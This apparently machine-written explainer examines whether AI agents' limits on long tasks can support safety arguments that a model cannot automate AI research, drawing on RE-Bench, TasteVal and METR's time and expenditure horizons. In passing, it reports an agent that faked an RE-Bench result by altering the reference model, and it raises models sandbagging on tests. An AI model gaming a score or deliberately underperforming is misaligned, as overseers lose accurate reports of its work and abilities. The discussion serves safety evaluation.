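# How task length separates AI research assistance from autonomous junior-researcher work

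## What the task-length limit claims, and which research work it must exclude

The task-length limit is the observation that AI agents succeed less often the longer a task would take a skilled person. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a code shell, to carry out a task over many steps. Agents match or beat human experts on machine-learning tasks of a few hours but do worse on longer ones. This pattern matters for safety because companies that build large models now use agents to help build the next ones, and some arguments that a model could not fully take over this work depend on the pattern.

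The fear behind those arguments is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better successor with no person directing the work, and the successor does the same. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. In the latest version found, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company says that automated AI research could speed up progress so much that every other danger on its list, including biological weapons and sabotage, would develop very quickly.

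An inability argument tries to show that a model is safe in some respect because it lacks a capability that the harm would require. Built on task length, it runs like this:

1. Improving an AI system without human direction takes research projects of at least a certain length, say several weeks of a skilled person's work.
2. This model fails at projects of that length.
3. So this model cannot drive its own improvement.

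The conclusion follows if the premises hold, so the dispute is about the premises. The claim about project length rests on how AI research is done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of how the company's own researchers use agents, describes a series of steps in which researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge the model, write the infrastructure to test the idea at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge what worked into a core training run. A failure at any step can delay the whole process. An agent that can handle each step for an hour or two but loses track of the project between steps does not finish it.

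That support is decent but not conclusive, because improvement may not need long projects at all. An agent that can only handle short tasks might still produce a better model by making several hundred half-day adjustments, each kept or dropped based on an automatic score. Tuning a training recipe works somewhat like that, but deciding which new method deserves a very expensive training run does not, since the score arrives only after the money is spent. Anyone who makes the argument therefore needs to explain why a series of short tasks would not lead to anything dangerous, which measurements of task length cannot show.

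The claim must also state the success rate below which a model "fails." A model that completes a three-week project one time in twenty fails at it in the ordinary sense, but a company that can run a hundred copies and easily tell good results from bad ones would still get the project done.

The argument appeals to developers because it does not depend on the model's intentions. Evidence about a model's goals is hard to get and easy to doubt, but if the model cannot do the research, its goals make no difference to this particular harm. Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, a safety case about the risk that AI systems sabotage work inside a company "may initially be relatively simple and rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects stronger evidence: code review and compartmentalisation, monitoring of the models' behaviour, and evidence that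 they have no propensity to deceive.

An earlier version of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), required the company to act as though a model had crossed a capability threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. For AI research, crossing the threshold meant stronger protection against theft of the model, plus a written case explaining how the company had dealt with the risks of "models pursuing misaligned goals". A sound inability argument spared Anthropic from writing that case, which is the much harder of the two obligations.

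A model's intentions can still matter, however, because a model that recognised a test and underperformed on purpose would look incapable when it wasn't. Anthropic warns in the 2026 policy that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. The argument is also narrow, because a finding about three-week projects doesn't rule out tampering with a training run, which might take an agent an afternoon.

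### Task length, time budget and time horizon

Task length is the time a skilled human needs for a task, however fast any agent completes it. A task that takes an expert eight hours and an agent forty minutes is an eight-hour task. Testers prefer to measure task length with a human baseline, which means timing a skilled person on the same task.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a non-profit evaluator) measures AI ability by how long tasks take people, so that it can compare results across tests. Models soon score near the maximum on a test, researchers write a harder one, and nobody can compare scores on the two. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR solved this problem by using human time as a scale for any task. METR could therefore place fragments of a programmer's day that last between one and thirty seconds on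 the same scale as RE-Bench, its set of machine-learning research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

A time budget is the number of hours that testers allow an agent or a person to spend on a task. It differs from task length, though the two are easy to confuse because both are measured in hours. The eight-hour task above is still an eight-hour task whether the agent gets one hour or thirty. Budgets matter because extra time does not help people and agents equally. On RE-Bench, experts gained more from it than the agents of 2024 did.

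The time horizon is the task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, which is 50% unless otherwise specified. Second Thoughts reports METR's values from early 2025, which are long out of date but show how to read the measure: about two seconds for GPT-2 (2019), about five minutes for an early version of GPT-4, and about fifty minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The last figure means that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would complete roughly half of the tasks that take a person fifty minutes. It does not mean that the model can work for fifty minutes before it fails, or that it completes every shorter task. Anyone who needs more reliability can use the 80% horizon, which is always shorter.

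How long a task takes a person is only a proxy for how hard it is for a machine, and the proxy works best within one kind of work. Second Thoughts gives the example of ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people could often solve in a few minutes each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never solved them, though it could complete many programming tasks that take people fifty minutes. A time horizon measured on software tasks therefore describes only software tasks. An argument about self-improvement needs task lengths and success rates from AI research, or a reason why the software figures carry over.

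### One project with an assistant and with a junior researcher

Suppose a team has an idea for a new training method and wants to know within three weeks whether it beats the current one. At 40 hours a week, that is 120 hours of a skilled person's time. OpenAI sorts its agents' work using a taxonomy from the research organisation Epoch AI that divides AI research and development into six phases. The table applies those phases to the project, using invented hours to give a sense of proportion.

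| Phase | Work in this project | Hours | Parts for an assistant | Parts left to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | Whether the method deserves a test, and what gain would count | 8 | A summary of earlier results | The decision |
| Design | The comparison run, the variants, the computing budget | 16 | Draft settings | What makes the comparison fair |
| Build | Training code, data, evaluations | 32 | Most of the code, in pieces of one to eight hours | Specifying the pieces, reviewing and joining them |
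| Run | Launching and watching the training runs | 16 | Monitoring, restarts after crashes | Whether to stop a run that looks bad |
| Analyse | Plots, bug checks, the size of the effect | 32 | Plots, tables, routine checks | Whether the effect is real |
| Communicate | Write-up and recommendation | 16 | A first draft | The recommendation |

In research assistance, an AI works on pieces of a project, and a human sets, checks and combines those pieces. An assistant could do well over half of the 120 hours of work here without taking on any piece longer than a day.

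The assistant's limits show when something goes wrong. Suppose that on the sixth day the new method looks 3% better than the old one. A careful researcher finds this suspicious, investigates, and discovers that the comparison run used an older version of the data, so two days of work have to be discarded. An AI assistant will plot the 3% improvement without questioning it, so the suspicion has to come from the person using it.

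Autonomous junior-researcher work means taking a research project that lasts days to weeks from a brief to a usable result, with no more supervision than a new hire gets. The agent would receive a page of instructions on the first Monday and perhaps half an hour of a senior colleague's time each week. It would have to question the 3% without a hint, decide that the rerun is worth two days, drop a planned variant to make time for it, and give the team an answer they can act on in the third week.

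For the inability argument, task length is how long the agent works between one human correction and the next. If a person corrects the agent every half day for three weeks, the project is 120 hours long, but the agent has done about thirty tasks of four hours each. When a company reports an agent's part in a month-long project, readers therefore learn very little unless the company also reports how often someone stepped in.

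Most current use of AI in OpenAI's research is assistance, according to the company's own accounts. In September it wrote that people still choose what to research and which findings deserve more work, and that they also make the decisions about scaling up, pausing or releasing a system. Very little of the text its agents produced was high-level planning. The agents were good enough at fixing faults in research infrastructure that one team stopped holding office hours for such problems.

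A November follow-up makes the border slightly less clear. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea they named for the model GPT-6 Astra, with AI models helping to implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them described ideas they had developed in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher said the main idea was their own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. This is still assistance, because a person set the problem and judged the answer, but Codex contributed to work in the "Design" row of the table. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, which covers the same post, lists research judgement and experiment planning among the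 agents' weak points and adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial human correction.

### Turning job titles into hours

Developers mostly define their research levels by naming a job, which doesn't specify how long a task takes. Converting a job title into hours requires fixed rates: 8 hours per working day, 40 per week, and about 167 per month (a 2,000-hour working year divided by twelve). OpenAI also uses an 8-hour day when comparing agent labour with human labour.

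In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it plausible that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern' to carry out*. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an AI research intern. It defined the term as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", and said these include "tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days".

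A few days is between 16 and 40 hours, so on length alone the intern overlaps with the shorter end of junior-researcher work. It still counts as assistance because the tasks are "well-defined" and carried out "under human direction", meaning that someone else has chosen the task and remains available. OpenAI's definition also gives no success rate, so "can carry out" could describe an agent that completes nine in ten such tasks or one that has completed a handful, and nobody can convert the phrase into a time horizon.

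The planned automated researcher has no stated task length. OpenAI describes a system "that can work under human supervision to further progress on deep learning and alignment". Fortune (2026) says it could set its own research questions, which is a larger change than moving from days to weeks. If that reading is right, the main difference between the intern and the researcher is who chooses the problem, and an inability argument based only on task length would not address it.

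Anthropic's 2025 policy included a job title, a rate of progress and a task length. A model would reach the AI R&D-4 level if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. This definition doesn't include a duration, but a new hire's projects run from days to weeks, so 40 to 167 hours is a reasonable equivalent in task length. However, "fully automate" covers the whole job, not only a typical project.

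The level above it, AI R&D-5, was "the ability to cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling means growth in training compute, adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024 compute had grown 4.2-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency 2.8-fold, and gains from post-training improvements 3-fold, which multiply to about 35-fold a year. A model would reach AI R&D-5 if Anthropic observed or projected two years of progress at that rate in a single year, which is 35², or 1,000-fold as Anthropic rounds it.

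The task length was part of a lower checkpoint, the ability to independently do a wide range of software engineering tasks that would take an expert 2 to 8 hours. To rule out both levels, Anthropic considered it enough to show that a model had not reached this checkpoint. This is a fairly strong inability argument, because an entry-level researcher's month contains plenty of 2-to-8-hour tasks, and a model that cannot do those cannot do the job. A model that passes the checkpoint may still be far from replacing anyone, but Anthropic can no longer use the checkpoint to rule out either level and has to test for the full threshold.

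On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the full AI R&D-4 threshold, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy. In the accompanying post, Anthropic (2026) explained that preset capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than expected. Models had clearly come near some of them, and the company often could not tell whether they had passed.

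Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the entry-level researcher from its threshold and instead set it at the point where a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could not tell whether this meant doubling progress or doubling researchers' productivity, which would not necessarily double progress. In April the company specified that it meant doubling progress.

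The July 2026 text gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is that Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration". For this, Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would see without significant AI contributions, and the automation of research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. For example, if ordinary progress multiplies effective compute by 9 in a year, double the rate means a factor of 81. Anthropic doesn't mention how long a task an agent can do in either case.

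| Level | Duration in the definition | In working hours | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: automated research intern | "A few days" | About 16–40 | Define and direct the tasks |
| OpenAI: automated AI researcher, planned for March 2028 | None | – | Supervise |
| Anthropic, 2025: checkpoint | 2–8 hours | 2–8 | Set the task |
| Anthropic, 2025: AI R&D-4 | None | About 40–167, by inference from a new hire's projects | Supervise as they would a new hire, by the same inference |
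| Anthropic, February 2026 | None for tasks; two years of progress in one | – | Not specified |
| Anthropic, July 2026: substitution | None | – | No research or engineering |
| Anthropic, July 2026: acceleration | None for tasks; double the rate of progress | – | Possibly a great deal |

The last row is a problem for anyone who relies on task length. Assistance alone could double the pace of progress, if it were good enough and people combined its outputs quickly enough. METR's investigation of Anthropic in autumn 2026 points that way. Anthropic told METR that AI was speeding up its research "primarily via AI assistance rather than fully autonomous contributions", as quoted in the newsletter thezvi. In 2025 Anthropic had ranked acceleration above automating an entry-level job, as though a model would automate the job first, but the order may well be the reverse. According to *Derived from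 Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic has since determined that it meets the threshold, based on the models it expects to build.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's equivalent define their own levels for AI that does AI research, and a claim addressed to either company has to use the wording in force when it is made. Anthropic changed the definition of its threshold three times between February and July 2026. A true claim that a model stays below "the AI research threshold" could become meaningless within months if it doesn't specify the version.

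A task-length argument can sensibly aim to exclude autonomous junior-researcher work, meaning AI research projects of roughly 40 to 167 hours that a model takes from a brief to a usable result with as much supervision as a new hire gets. Setting the bar lower, at a few hours or a few days of well-specified work, would mean denying abilities that agents already have in part. Setting it at the replacement of an entire research staff would give no warning, because a model could run hundreds of three-week projects and still fall short. At the junior level, the argument can help assess whether a model could run its own improvement, but not how fast people improve AI with the model's help. A developer worried about that speed needs different evidence.

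## Comparing agents and human experts under equal budgets

The most direct way to find out whether a model falls short of junior-researcher work is to give agents and skilled people the same problem and budget, then compare their results. Early comparisons lasted a few hours. In a recent one, experts worked for a median of 67 hours each, which is within the range of 40 to 167 hours that must be ruled out for the inability argument to hold.

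*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared AI agents with 61 human experts on seven research-engineering problems. The experts made 71 attempts, each eight hours long. Each problem, or environment, provides a weak but working solution, a computer for running experiments, and a score for whatever the solver submits. The problems have no single right answer, so the score measures how good the result is.

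Neev Parikh of METR explained the design in the Cognitive Revolution interview *Can AIs do AI R&D?* METR wanted a low floor, so that solvers score something early, and a high ceiling, so that nobody reaches the maximum within eight hours. The solutions could not already be on the internet, and no environment could need more than eight GPUs, the processors used to train models. METR chose time as the shared budget because it was simplest. A budget in dollars would have required varying the spending on computing and on labour separately, which is hard with dozens of human experts.

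In one environment, the solver must minimize the running time of a script that trains a language model. The script must still produce nearly the same model, so an honest solver looks for wasted computation. One agent skipped the training, altered the reference model it was supposed to match, and used the altered copy as its own result. This met the formal criteria with a training time of zero. Testers therefore have to read what agents did before they trust a score.

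In another environment, the solver has to work out what is wrong with a damaged language model and repair it. The score depends on the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. This task involves more diagnosis, and a wrong guess about the damage can use up much of the time.

To compare environments that measure seconds with environments that measure loss, RE-Bench puts the results on a common scale:

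score = (result − starting solution) / (reference solution − starting solution)

The starting solution scores 0, and a strong reference solution scores 1. For example, if the damaged model starts with a loss of 6 and the reference repair lowers it to 2, a solver's final loss of 3 gives a score of (3 − 6) / (2 − 6) = 0.75. In eight hours, 82% of the expert attempts scored above zero and 24% matched or beat the reference.

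### Best-of-k, and how it changes the verdict

An agent with eight hours can spend them on one long run or on sixteen half-hour runs that each start from scratch. In best-of-k, testers run the agent k separate times, score every run and keep the best. The total budget is k times the length of one run.

Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Parikh, summarised the results by saying that the leading models of 2024 placed between the 10th and 40th percentile of the human experts over eight hours, and did significantly better when testers ran several independent trials and kept the best. Those agents made progress almost immediately but later tended to get stuck in loops, and starting afresh gets them out.

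An example with invented scores shows how much the comparison depends on k, the number of runs the agent gets. Suppose an agent can find one good idea, worth a score of 0.8. A half-hour run finds it 10% of the time and otherwise scores 0.2. A two-hour run finds it 20% of the time and otherwise scores 0.3, and an eight-hour run finds it 30% of the time and otherwise scores 0.4. An expert who works for eight hours scores 0.9 half the time and 0.4 the other half. If p is the chance that one run finds the idea, the chance that at least one of k runs finds it is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

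| Solver | Runs | Total hours | Chance of at least one success | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 1 of 8 hours | 8 | 30% | 0.52 |
| Agent | 4 of 2 hours | 8 | 59% | 0.60 |
| Agent | 16 of half an hour | 8 | 81% | 0.69 |
| Expert | 1 of 8 hours | 8 | 50% | 0.65 |
| Agent | 64 of half an hour | 32 | 99.9% | 0.80 |
| Experts | 4 of 8 hours | 32 | 94% | 0.87 |

With an eight-hour budget, the same agent beats the expert if the tester splits the time into sixteen runs, but loses if the tester uses one run or four. To argue that an agent can't do a task, the tester should use the split that works best for the agent, because a developer who wanted the result would do the same. A single long run is a better guide to ordinary delegated work, where people don't want to read sixteen drafts.

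Adding more half-hour runs also never raises the agent's score above 0.8, because the agent cannot come up with a better idea.

Keeping the best run works only if the scores are reliable. When scores are noisy, the highest-scoring run is often just the luckiest, and more runs make this worse. A careful tester re-scores that run or judges it on data the solver has never seen.

### What the 2024 result shows about long tasks

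In the original RE-Bench comparison, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had a total of two hours per environment. At eight hours the experts narrowly led, and at 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. People often cite this as evidence that humans outperform agents once tasks get long.

However, the 32 hours were a total "across different attempts". Each expert attempt lasted eight hours, so a human budget of 32 hours means four attempts with the best one kept. The result shows that picking the best of four experts helped more than giving the agents four times as many hours. In the invented example, too, the experts are ahead at 32 hours, although none of them has worked for more than eight. RE-Bench did not test whether a person who spent 32 hours on one problem would beat an agent.

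The remaining change, between two hours and eight, did happen within single sittings. Labenz noted that people need time to orient themselves and accomplish little in the first two hours. That makes the fourfold lead less impressive than it sounds, since a ratio becomes large when the lower score is close to zero. Somebody who already knew the code would presumably have started faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* similarly warns that its time horizons are closer to what a "low-context person", such as a new hire, can accomplish than to a day's work by an established professional. But a capable newcomer is roughly the right comparison for an argument about junior researchers.

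The agents have changed far more than the experts since then. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* lists results from METR's released run logs, with each run counted as a pass or a fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passes about 45% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 about 62%, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, about 97%. These pass rates don't measure how far a 2026 agent would beat an expert on the scaled scores of 2024. But when a model passes nearly every time, RE-Bench has almost no room left to measure improvement, and it can no longer support a claim that a current model lacks some ability.

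### Later comparisons over hours and days

PaperBench, a 2025 test in which agents and researchers try to reproduce published machine-learning papers, gave the researchers up to 48 hours. The agents had 12 hours, or at most 36 in an extended run, so the budgets were not quite equal. METR (2026) cites it together with RE-Bench as evidence that agents outperform people on small budgets and fall behind on large ones. The evidence is stronger because the two tests involve different kinds of work, but both tested models that developers have long since replaced.

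Anthropic has asked successive models to speed up the same piece of model-training code. Its models made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs 4 to 8 hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

The estimate of human hours covers only a 4-fold gain, so the time an expert would need to reach 52-fold is unknown. If each further fourfold gain took as long as the first, an expert would need 11 to 23 hours, since 52-fold is about 2.9 successive fourfold gains. Later gains usually take longer than early ones, so the true figure could be much higher, and some experts might never reach 52-fold. The result does show that Anthropic's models can do an expert's day of work on a task like this one, but it is weak evidence about whether they could do a three-week project.

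*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) looks at first like a better test of long tasks. It ran seven models on 36 tasks in model development, system optimisation, puzzles and GPU programming, with three attempts per model at each task, for a total of 756 runs. As in RE-Bench, the score places each result relative to a weak starting solution and an expert's reference solution.

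The 2 to 12 hours allowed for each task are the agent's time budget, not the task's length. The comparison includes expert-written solutions but no timed human attempts, so it can't show whether people would overtake the agents, or at what time budget.

The study is more informative about repeated runs. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, both across all three runs (0.739) and when only the best of the three counted (0.790). The gap between the strongest and weakest models was 0.237 on the three-run average but only 0.122 on the best run. On GPU programming, Opus 4.7 led on the three-run average and GPT-5.5 on the best run. Weaker models can often reach a competitive solution but do so less consistently, and reporting only the best run hides this inconsistency.

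Li and colleagues also had AI judges assess whether the solutions were new. Of the 252 best solutions, one per model and task, the judges classed three as novel. The rest mostly adapted or combined established techniques. Li and colleagues describe the agents as engineering optimisers, which is fair for these models, but the runs ended on July 10 and several stronger models have appeared since.

### Experts and agents over 67 hours

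*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), the closest thing to a new RE-Bench, compared 20 models with 24 experts on eight new research tasks. It was designed to measure how well a person or model designs experiments and interprets the results, separately from how well they write code. Participants therefore only describe experiments, and a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, runs them and reports back. The agent is not told whether it is working for a human or a model.

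The agents and the experts each had 40 hours of compute on a single H100 GPU and at most 120 hours of elapsed time. The experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and each was paid for 4 to 16 hours of background reading before starting. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

The real tasks are secret, to keep them out of training data, but Jaffe and Sherburn published one that they did not use. The solver gets about 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score is the model's average loss on clean text, with all languages weighted equally. The pool contains 1.2 billion tokens of German and only 12 million of Zulu. Giving each language an equal share, about 55 million tokens, would mean using the Zulu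 text more than four times. The solver has to decide whether that much repetition is worthwhile, how to filter out spam and cookie notices, and which experiment would settle the question using the least of the budget.

The best expert attempt at each task was the baseline. The performance multiplier compares the model's final score with the expert's. The compute multiplier compares the GPU time each needed to reach the same score, so a model that needs 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40 has a compute multiplier of 2.

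| Model | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |
| Best expert per task | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Claude Opus 5.5 is ahead on both measures, but the uncertainty is wide, with 95% intervals of 1.15 to 4.37 for compute and 1.01 to 1.31 for performance. The comparison somewhat favored the humans, because it compared the best of at least two experts with each model's average over six runs.

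Opus 5.5's lead over the experts did not shrink with a larger budget, contrary to what the RE-Bench pattern would suggest. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut all the runs short at various points from 10 GPU hours onwards, Opus 5.5's compute multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4. They found no clear evidence that more GPU time would have put the experts ahead. Older models stopped improving sooner. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their test score after the first 30 GPU hours, compared with 43% for Claude Fable 5.1.

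This is the strongest evidence here against a simple rule that people always outperform agents on tasks that last for days. But it falls short of testing autonomous junior-researcher work, because every task is a precise problem with a fast, clean score, runs on one GPU, and requires no coordination. The experts may also have lost time to the format, since they had to rewrite rejected proposals, although the rejections used no GPU time. They had an average of 5.6 proposals rejected per run, against 0.5 for Opus 5.5, and three quarters of those rejections were for descriptions that left too much unspecified.

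### When equal budgets are not equally used

Agents often stop well before they use up their budget. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two long research runs that each used less than half the money budgeted for model use. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had recommended rejection. The paper also cites PostTrainBench, a test in which the testers told GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early.

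Whether to make an agent use its full budget depends on the purpose of the comparison. A tester who wants to know how the agent behaves when left alone should let it stop, because giving up early is a real weakness in anyone running a project. But a developer can fix this weakness by repeating a one-line instruction to keep working, so it shouldn't be the basis for arguing that agents can't do the work.

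Using more compute does not guarantee a better result either. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten agents each had up to 1,000 GPU-hours to train a language model, which was compared with a finished model from the chip company NVIDIA. The best agent closed a median of 76% of the gap to NVIDIA's model across 12 benchmarks. Across the ten agents, GPU-hours had almost no correlation with benchmark progress (−0.01) and a weak negative one with human ratings (−0.21). Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 GPU-hours, and people preferred its model to those of two agents that had each used about 1,000. With only ten agents these correlations are rough, but they make it seem unlikely that more compute alone would have fixed the weaker results.

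For the same number of hours, an agent also costs far less than an expert. On Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, a run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, about 3% of the $9,123 for an expert's run, which was mostly salary. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also puts the ratio at roughly 3% for tasks of the length at which models succeed half the time. For the price of one expert run, a company could therefore buy about thirty agent runs and keep the best.

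### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed making the comparison in dollars from the start. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget x at which the improvement the agent achieves, A(x), equals the improvement humans achieve, H(x). The agent achieves more than humans on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

The two curves cross only if returns diminish faster for agents than for people. METR uses an apple-picking analogy to explain why they might. An agent that can reach only the low apples may beat a person on a $1,000 budget, but running it a second time won't double the gain, because most of those apples are already gone. The agent in the best-of-k example has the same problem when it reaches 0.8.

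METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. In an April post, METR (2026) gave reasons for using such contests: the work resembles real AI research, the history of records gives a rough idea of the human effort behind each gain, and agents can compete under comparable conditions.

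METR based its cost for human progress on two estimates of the hours worked. Two prolific contributors reported spending about 140 hours on six records that together gave a 9.8% speed-up, or 14 hours per 1%. An AI judge estimated 10 hours per 1% from the code changes. Its estimates were too low for the records METR could check, so METR multiplied them by 1.58, which gives about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500 per 1%.

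METR then gave six models one run each, starting from record 78, which had a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 GPUs and about $10,000 to spend over five days. METR re-ran each apparent improvement at least 40 times, since a lucky timing can look like progress. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so both had a horizon of $0. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300.

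Claude Opus 4.8 had the top figure. With $3,300, which pays for 22 hours of human labour, people would be expected to gain about 1.3%, and the agent had gained about as much by the time it had spent that amount. It then improved very little and finished at roughly 1.5%, while $10,000 of human work would be expected to gain about 4%. People have put an estimated 1,650 hours of labour, or $250,000, into the whole contest, so METR concluded that agents working alone had barely affected it.

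The exact horizons deserve little trust, because they depend heavily on the assumed price of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumption changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold, and at the lowest price GPT-5.5 ranks ahead of it. The real human cost is probably above METR's estimate, which leaves out the work behind the papers that contributors drew on. One of the two people interviewed had also spent around 500 hours over a year thinking and chatting about ideas.

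The cost figures for agents and humans also cover different things. METR excluded the contributors' computing costs, which were only $3,000 to $4,000 each across all their records. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the agents' costs, partly because the agents had 32 GPUs available at all times and used them inefficiently. METR thinks a more efficient setup would reduce the agents' costs but would be unlikely to raise their maximum speed-up.

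Other weaknesses in the comparison make the agents look better than they were. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and called most of the changes "fiddling with knobs". Some of the rejected changes depended on the exact finishing line, such as freezing part of the model when it had almost reached it. OpenAI and Anthropic may also have trained their models on this contest, as neither has said whether it does.

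The comparison covers only one contest, with one run per model and no people working alongside the agents. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR's test did not include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, which are all newer than the models it tested.

The measure may stop working with newer models. On the four tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plotted score against money, Opus 5.5 did better than the experts at lower cost throughout, so the curves never crossed and the horizon was undefined. METR had anticipated this and wrote that if it happened across all of frontier AI research, many definitions of automated AI research would be met.

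Newer models are probably only part of the reason for the different results. The contributors to NanoGPT had used up most of the known techniques by early 2026, and later records relied increasingly on new ideas, which took about eight times as much effort per 1% improvement as borrowed ones. Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks were new, so known techniques could still improve results substantially. They had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found no newly invented components. Their experts' submissions contained none either. Opus 5.5 beat the experts at choosing and combining existing methods within 40 GPU hours. The NanoGPT contest would test whether it can keep making progress once existing methods run out, but METR's runs there used only older models.

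## Estimating a time horizon from successes and failures

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which summarises an agent's results on a couple of hundred tasks that take people from seconds to more than a day. METR times people on the tasks once and can reuse those times for each new model. Contests on a handful of problems show whether agents or people do better on those problems, and testers have to hire experts again for each new set.

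### Tasks, people and runs

METR takes its tasks from RE-Bench, a broader collection called HCAST, and SWAA, a set of very short software tasks. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each task must be self-contained and have a clear success criterion that a program can check.

A task also has to be a single piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried.

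METR then pays skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that there are usually about four attempts per task. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If three people succeed in 2, 4 and 8 hours, the task length is 4 hours, while the ordinary average would be 4.7. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable measurement, often because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate of the task length.

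METR first tries each agent on a small, separate set of tasks to choose its tools and settings and to fix failures unrelated to ability. The agent then makes six independent runs at every task in the main set, about a thousand runs in all, with a limit on time and on the amount of text it may produce. Each run ends as a success or a failure.

### The curve and a worked example

METR next fits a logistic curve, which turns task length into a predicted probability of success:

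ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

- t is the task length, here in hours.
- log₂(t) is its logarithm to base 2, which rises by one whenever the length doubles.
- p is the probability that the agent succeeds on a task of length t, so p / (1 − p) is the odds of success and the left side is their natural logarithm.
- α is the agent's log-odds of success on a one-hour task.
- β is the slope, the amount by which the log-odds fall with each doubling of length.

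METR chooses the α and β that best fit the recorded successes and failures. It gives less weight to tasks in a large family of similar ones, so a family of four tasks counts twice as much as a single task instead of four times.

At a 50% success rate the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the odds are four to one, and ln 4 is about 1.39. The distance between the two horizons therefore gives the slope:

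β = 1.39 / log₂(50% horizon / 80% horizon)

If a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, the first is 5.16 times the second, or 2.37 doublings, so β is 1.39 / 2.37, or about 0.59. Each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a bit under half. An 80-hour project is five times as long as a 16-hour one, which is 2.32 doublings. Its log-odds of success are −0.59 × 2.32, or about −1.36, and the predicted success rate is 1 / (1 + e^1.36), or about 20%.

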